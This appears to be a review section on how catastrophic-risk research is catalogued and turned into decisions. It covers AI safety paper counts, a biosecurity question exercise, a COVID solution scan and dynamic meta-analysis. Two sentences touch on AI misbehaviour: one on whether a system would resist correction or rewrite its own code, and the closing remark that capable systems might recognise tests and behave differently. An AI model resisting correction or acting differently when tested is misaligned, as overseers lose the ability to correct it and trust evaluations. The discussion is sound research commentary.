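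Several recent reviews count AI safety research directly, and each defines it differently. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched for papers that combine terms for AI with variants of "safe", "robust" or "align", then screened the results by hand. They wanted to show that AI safety is a broader subject than existential risk. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to sort conference papers by their titles and abstracts. Silva defined safety more narrowly, as work to align, interpret or secure highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Silva adopted this definition to criticise it for leaving out racial harm.

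*Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as neglected risks of AI, also counts safety papers at leading conferences, but finds that the dominant topic is "information hazards". The broadest count is *AI safety*, a page of statistics from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University. ETO's *How we define AI safety* includes any research on making AI systems work as intended, with few harmful side effects, in real-world conditions.

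| Review | Sources searched | Period | AI safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Web of Science and Scopus, plus papers traced from 11 influential ones | Up to November 2023 | 383 |
| Silva | Ten AI conferences | 2020–2025 | 2,182 |
| *Brainrot* | Leading AI conferences | 2025 only | Over 2,000 |
| ETO | English-language research | 2019–2024 | About 56,000 |

The last figure is an estimate based on ETO's statement that 11,829 articles with an American author make up 21% of the total. Much of the variation in the table comes from differing definitions. For 2025, Silva's percentages imply about 1,290 safety papers among about 20,000, while *Brainrot* has over 2,000 among about 18,000.

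Even by the narrower of these two figures, the ten conferences accepted more than eight times as many AI safety papers in 2025 as Jehn and colleagues found on all global catastrophic risks in 2023. Silva also found that safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, so most of this growth came after the votes in Shackelford's 2018 analysis. Conference proceedings also do not include laboratory reports, forum posts or preprints that no conference accepted.

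Many of these papers concern ordinary failures of present systems, and TERRA's criteria would rightly exclude them. In Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review, the largest group of papers deals with noisy data and outliers, and the smallest deals with undesirable behaviour. The smallest group includes work on whether an AI system would accept correction and what it might do if it could rewrite its own code, questions that are much closer to the usual arguments about AI and extinction.

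That ranking partly reflects where Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched. They say that they probably missed important preprints, and that they did not cover discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where some of the communities most concerned with extinction publish. Their search term "robust" would also have favoured papers on noise. So a catalogue search can distort the balance of topics as well as the total number of papers, and a larger sample from the same catalogues would not correct the distortion.

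Each country's share of the research also depends on which literature is counted. In ETO's data, the United States accounts for 21% of AI safety articles, China for 12% and the United Kingdom for 4%. Jehn's figure for the United States and the United Kingdom is 60%. The shares are not strictly comparable, since ETO lacks the nationality of some authors, but the difference is large. Between 2019 and 2024, China's output grew by 365%, compared with 66% for the United States. Anyone who used the existential risk literature to find out who works on AI safety would overlook much of the Chinese research.

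TERRA is therefore a reasonable place to look for explicit arguments about whether AI could cause a global catastrophe, but a poor one for technical work on preventing it. Shackelford and colleagues suggested that, if the whole subject proved too large to synthesise, researchers could use the same methods to search for narrower topics, such as artificial intelligence. Haselwimmer similarly proposed separate keywords or a separate classifier for each cluster. For AI, such a search would also have to cover the forums and the laboratories' own publications, and someone would have to decide which technical papers bear on catastrophic risk when their authors do not say.

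## From a list of papers to a decision: expert judgement and weighted evidence

A government with a complete list of papers on catastrophic risk would still not know which risk to tackle first. In the *Futures* paper, Shackelford and colleagues imagine a "Doomsday Database" of all the available evidence on the probability and impact of each class of risk. Researchers would extract the figures from the literature, and users could then put the most likely or most destructive risks first. They could also look for risks that would hit the same critical system, such as food supplies, and prepare for them together. This is hard to do with TERRA because it sorts papers by the cause of a disaster.

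The developers admit that it is "difficult to see" how anyone could get from a crowdsourced bibliography to the Doomsday Database. They take some encouragement from the progress of Conservation Evidence, but its reviewers record what happened when people tried an action. The Doomsday Database would hold estimates of how likely a disaster is and how much harm it would do. A government choosing between storing food and tightening laboratory rules would also need to know how much each measure helps.

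Shackelford has worked on two other methods relevant to this gap. One is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting and combining experts' judgements. The other is dynamic meta-analysis, which lets users filter and weight the studies and recalculate the result.

### Eighty questions for British biosecurity

In 2018 the British government published a biological security strategy that did not specify what research it would need. Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues (2021) set out to supply a research agenda in *80 questions for UK biological security*. Luke Kemp led the exercise, and Shackelford was one of the paper's 39 co-authors.

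In April 2019 a panel of six invited 59 experts, and 41 accepted. They came from 12 universities, five government agencies, five other institutes, one business and Parliament. The organisers asked each for 5 to 25 questions. Every question had to have a factual answer that did not depend on value judgements and that a realistic study could find. The participants consulted another 168 experts, 60 of whom supplied questions directly. After merging overlapping entries, the organisers had 450 questions in six categories.

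They then cut the list in two stages. First, 32 participants voted anonymously for the top 10% of questions in each category they knew well enough to judge. Eight people voted in all six categories and seven in only one. Second, 35 participants met in Cambridge for a day in July 2019 to reword, drop and rank the questions as gold, silver or bronze. By the final session they had 80 gold, 47 silver and 46 bronze questions. In that session, the whole group demoted 11 gold questions and promoted eight silver and three bronze ones. They sought consensus until the final session, the only one in which they took majority votes.

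Of the final 80 questions, 18 concern disease, 17 governance and policy, 15 invasive species, 13 deliberate misuse, 11 communication and behaviour, and 6 bioengineering. One is how to make a quarantine effective and get people to comply with it, which the group chose months before anyone had heard of COVID-19. The counts do not rank the dangers, because the panel had deliberately invited specialists in each subject and small groups worked on the categories separately.

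Some of the questions may not meet the organisers' standard. One asks what principles and policies Britain should adopt for new species, such as those made with de-extinction technology, and no study could settle that without a value judgement. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that participants in such exercises tend to prefer general questions to specific ones, and the facilitators pushed for a mixture.

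The main criticism of the method is that the choice of experts limits the result. Kemp and colleagues concede that none of the participants specialised in laboratory safety or antibiotic resistance, but argue that the panel drew on a wide range of disciplines and occupations, and that a comparably diverse group would probably produce similar questions. That may be true, but they didn't run the exercise with a second group to test it.

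Beard and Hobson's anthology includes a chapter by Kemp and Carla Zoe Cremer, which the editors summarise as a critique of the original approach to existential risk as elitist and methodologically limited. Cremer and Kemp want more participatory and democratic methods. A broader group would not fully answer their criticism. The biosecurity exercise included officials and a parliamentarian, but only by invitation.

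For existential risk, I would expect the treatment of unlikely events to matter more than any missing specialism.

 

Kemp and colleagues took no specific steps to find neglected questions about low-probability, high-impact events. They cite a review by Goodwin and Wright, who found that no forecasting method they examined did enough to anticipate such events and recommended appointing devil's advocates to challenge the prevailing view. Voting and consensus tend to remove an idea that only one person takes seriously. In TERRA, by contrast, a single "relevant" vote keeps a paper in the bibliography.

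It is also unclear how often such lists change what researchers do. Kemp and colleagues point to an earlier exercise on Antarctic research that significantly affected policy and funding. But after conservation scientists compiled 100 priority questions in 2008, nearly a decade passed without a published study of progress on them, according to *Ten‐year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*. For that paper, Jucker, Wintle, Shackelford and colleagues used a questionnaire and a literature review to assess each question for relevance and effort.

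### 519 ways to slow a virus

The second exercise was a "solution scan", which aims to list every practical option for dealing with a problem before anyone decides which are best. In *A solution scan of societal options to reduce transmission and spread*, Sutherland, Taylor and colleagues (2021) looked for ways to slow SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, without drugs or vaccines. William Sutherland led the scan, and Shackelford, one of 32 co-authors, helped with the investigation, figures and editing.

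The team began in March 2020 with options that its members knew from fields such as epidemiology, public health, behavioural science and business. They added ideas from journals, government guidance and newspapers in several languages, and from appeals on social media. Their 2020 preprint listed 275 options. It attracted considerable media coverage, and policymakers and members of the public sent in more suggestions. By August 2021 the list had grown to 519 options.

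Unlike the biosecurity group, the team did not vote on or score the options. They left out ideas with no credible basis, such as destroying 5G phone masts, but kept some that might not work or might do harm. Closing pubs earlier, for instance, could reduce contact between drinkers, or increase it by sending them all into the street at once. Sutherland and colleagues stress that the options are "not recommendations".

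They illustrate the next step with an imaginary museum that wants to reopen safely. Its managers might pick ten relevant options from the list, such as timed tickets, one-way routes and removing benches where groups gather. They would then have to consider each option's likely effectiveness, cost, fairness and side effects, which the list does not cover.

A long list can still be useful because people often overlook options. Sutherland and colleagues cite a study of 92 conservation practitioners responsible for dealing with a particular problem. On average, they knew of only 57% of the interventions that a solution scan had found.

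The two exercises produced research priorities and options for action, but neither team asked its experts to estimate the probability of a pandemic or measured how far any intervention would reduce that probability. A Doomsday Database would need figures like these. Experts can supply probabilities too, but a survey of methods for quantifying existential hazards in Beard and Hobson's anthology concludes that no method is perfect and that researchers should apply them more rigorously and transparently.

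### Adjusting a meta-analysis to local conditions

When many studies have measured the same effect, a decision-maker can rely less on opinion. But a worldwide average may not apply to a particular place. *Dynamic meta-analysis* (Shackelford, Martin and colleagues, 2021), which Shackelford led, describes Metadataset, a website that lets users recalculate the average for their own circumstances.

The example concerns cover crops, which farmers grow over the winter instead of leaving the soil bare. They then grow a cash crop in the summer. For each comparison, the software calculates a response ratio:

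*R* = cash crop yield after cover crops ÷ cash crop yield without them

A ratio of 1 means no effect, and 0.87 means a 13% lower yield. The software averages the natural logarithms of the ratios, so a doubling and a halving cancel out. It also accounts for cases where several measurements come from the same study.

To weight a result properly, the software needs its variance, a measure of uncertainty. Many papers don't report this, but the software can estimate it as *v* = (*L* ÷ *Z*)², where *L* is the logarithm of the ratio and *Z* is a statistic derived from the reported P value. The P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no effect, and researchers usually call a result "significant" if it is below 0.05. If a paper reports only that a result was significant, the software assumes a P value of 0.025. Users can change this assumption or switch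 off the estimate.

The developers imagine a user who wants to know about irrigated farms in California with brassicas, such as mustard, as the cover crop. Brassicas do not add nitrogen to the soil as legumes do, and they can release chemicals that harm later plants, so there is a good reason to consider them separately. The user runs these analyses:

| Analysis | Evidence | Change in cash crop yield | P value |
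|---|---|---|---|
| All cover crops | 316 data points, 38 publications | 0% (from 4% lower to 4% higher) | 0.98 |
| Brassicas on irrigated US farms | 14 data points, 2 publications | 13% lower (from 30% lower to 9% higher) | 0.24 |
| Meta-regression for US brassicas | All the data | 9% lower (from 12% to 5% lower) | Below 0.0001 |
| US brassicas, irrigated or not | 30 data points, 3 publications | Lower | 0.04 |
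| The same, with one study at half weight | 30 data points, 3 publications | 17% lower | 0.02 |

The second and third results are compatible, even though only the third is significant. Filtering leaves so little data that the effect could be anywhere from a large loss to a modest gain. Meta-regression uses all the data to model how the effect varies with country and type of cover crop, which gives a much narrower range. But the best-fitting model did not include irrigation, so its estimate is for American brassicas in general.

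The user therefore drops the irrigation filter, which brings in a third publication, so she now has studies on maize, beans and tomatoes. She is mainly interested in grains and pulses, so she gives the tomato study a weight of 0.5, and the estimated loss becomes 17%. A summary table in the paper labels this result as irrigated, but according to the text she had already removed that filter. She has also filtered by country rather than by state. Her conclusion about irrigated Californian farms is plausible, but it is based on three studies that only partly match them.

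### What users gain from control, and how they could misuse it

In an ordinary meta-analysis, the researchers decide which studies to include and which subgroups to report, but they cannot anticipate every farmer's combination of crop, climate and soil. Metadataset users can make these choices themselves and keep a weak but local study that a reviewer would have excluded. They can also test whether a conclusion holds under different assumptions. In the brassica example, the loss remained significant when the user changed the settings for missing data.

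The same freedom makes it easier to get a convenient answer. Shackelford and colleagues warn of "data dredging", or running so many analyses that one is likely to look significant by chance, and "cherry picking", or reporting only the analysis that suits a political agenda. Their own example shows how easily data dredging could happen without bad intent. The user runs five analyses, and a simple correction for multiple tests multiplies each P value by five. The P value of the last result then rises from 0.02 to 0.11, so it is no longer significant, although the meta-regression result remains clearly significant.

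They suggest that users could commit to their filters in advance, or that the software could limit the number of analyses. They leave the details to later work with the people who would use these protocols. They also argue that withholding the tool could be worse, if decision-makers then ignored the evidence because it did not seem relevant to them. This defence is reasonable when people use the tool to explore the data, but a government would need a protocol before using it to justify a controversial policy.

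### From effects to priorities

A reliable estimate of one effect is not enough to make a decision that involves several goals. In *Evidence Synthesis as the Basis for Decision Analysis* (2019), Shackelford, Kelsey and colleagues had already tried to connect evidence reviews to such decisions. They worked with The Nature Conservancy, a conservation organisation, on farmland and rangeland in California. They started from summaries of 323 publications on how 20 farming practices affect seven ecosystem services, including crop production, soil fertility and biodiversity.

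A group of 23 academics, consultants and Conservancy staff read the summaries and scored each practice for benefits, harms and the certainty of the evidence, from 0 to 100. About ten people scored each combination of practice and service. They worked anonymously, saw the group's median scores and comments, and scored a practice again if at least a third of them disagreed with its classification. These experts interpreted the evidence in the summaries, whereas the biosecurity participants drew on their own knowledge.

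The next step turns the scores into priorities. For its effect on crop production, compost scored 50 for benefits, 10 for harms and 75 for certainty:

1. Divide the benefits by the highest benefits score for any practice: 50 ÷ 90 = 0.56.
2. Reverse the harms, so that less harm earns a higher value: (100 − 10) ÷ 100 = 0.90.
3. Average the two values and multiply by the certainty: 0.73 × 0.75 = 0.55.
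4. Divide by the best result for crop production: 0.55 ÷ 0.75 = 0.73.

The software multiplies this figure by the weight the user gives to crop production, then adds the results for the other services and for cost. With equal weights, cover crops came first and compost a close second. Cover crops did poorly on crop production, but their benefits for soil and water outweighed this. Compost came first for two imaginary users, one who cared only about crops and soil and one who cared only about biodiversity and climate.

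The project cost about £125,000, perhaps as much as two systematic reviews, though its rapid reviews were less robust. By default, the software scores a practice zero on any goal with no adequate studies, which gives well-studied practices an advantage in the ranking. When the researchers replaced those zeros with 0.5, planting flowers rose from seventh place to fifth. They warn that users could keep changing the weights until their preferred option wins.

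### Decisions about disasters that have not happened

A response ratio requires results with and without an intervention, and no such results exist for human extinction. Events such as the 1918 influenza pandemic and the Second World War each killed more than 10 million people, but they are too few and too different for anyone to estimate the effect of a precaution by comparing them.

Shackelford and colleagues suggest that weighting studies by relevance, a technique called recalibration that they took from earlier work, could help in subjects with no completely relevant evidence. A user could include studies of smaller disasters and give them low weights. But an ordinary weighted average depends only on the relative weights. Giving every study a weight of 0.1 produces the same answer as giving them all a weight of 1, so the result would not show that all the evidence was remote from the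 question.

Researchers can sometimes measure an intermediate outcome instead. Sutherland and colleagues suggest judging a campaign for face masks by how many people wear them correctly, since other studies link mask use to infection rates. Similarly, researchers could measure how long a country's food stores would last or how often laboratories follow safety rules. Someone would still have to judge how much these things would matter in a global catastrophe.

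Decision analysis is easier to transfer because it can use expert scores where there are no measurements, and the 2019 paper proposes hybrids of this kind. But the paper's scoring rules would need to change. Multiplying by certainty makes sense when a farmer chooses between compost and manure, but it would rank unprecedented risks lower simply because little is known about them, as would scoring missing evidence as zero. The experts' scores would also be harder to trust, given that TERRA's volunteers often disagreed about the much simpler question of whether a paper was relevant.

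This is why it matters that TERRA counts philosophical arguments as evidence. The *Futures* paper suggests the Doomsday Database could serve partly as a "knowledge base" to support arguments about how to define existential risk and help explain it to the public. An argument about the value of future lives could also inform how much weight a decision-maker gives to preventing extinction. Others could then see how far the ranking depended on that argument.

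AI risk poses the same problems. Shackelford does not appear to have published an expert elicitation on it, and none of the five publications on CSER's profile of him is one. In Beard and Hobson's anthology, Shahar Avin, another of TERRA's developers, surveys ways of exploring the future of AI. He sees particular potential in role-playing exercises, which can help people think through a scenario but do not measure its probability.

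Some work on AI safety does produce repeated measurements. Researchers can test a safeguard on many models and record how often it fails, and a dynamic meta-analysis could let users filter those results by model or task. The analysis would be most useful for decisions about systems similar to the ones tested. The usual arguments about catastrophe concern more capable systems, which might behave differently or recognise that they were being tested. The existing results cannot show how much weight they should get in decisions about those systems.
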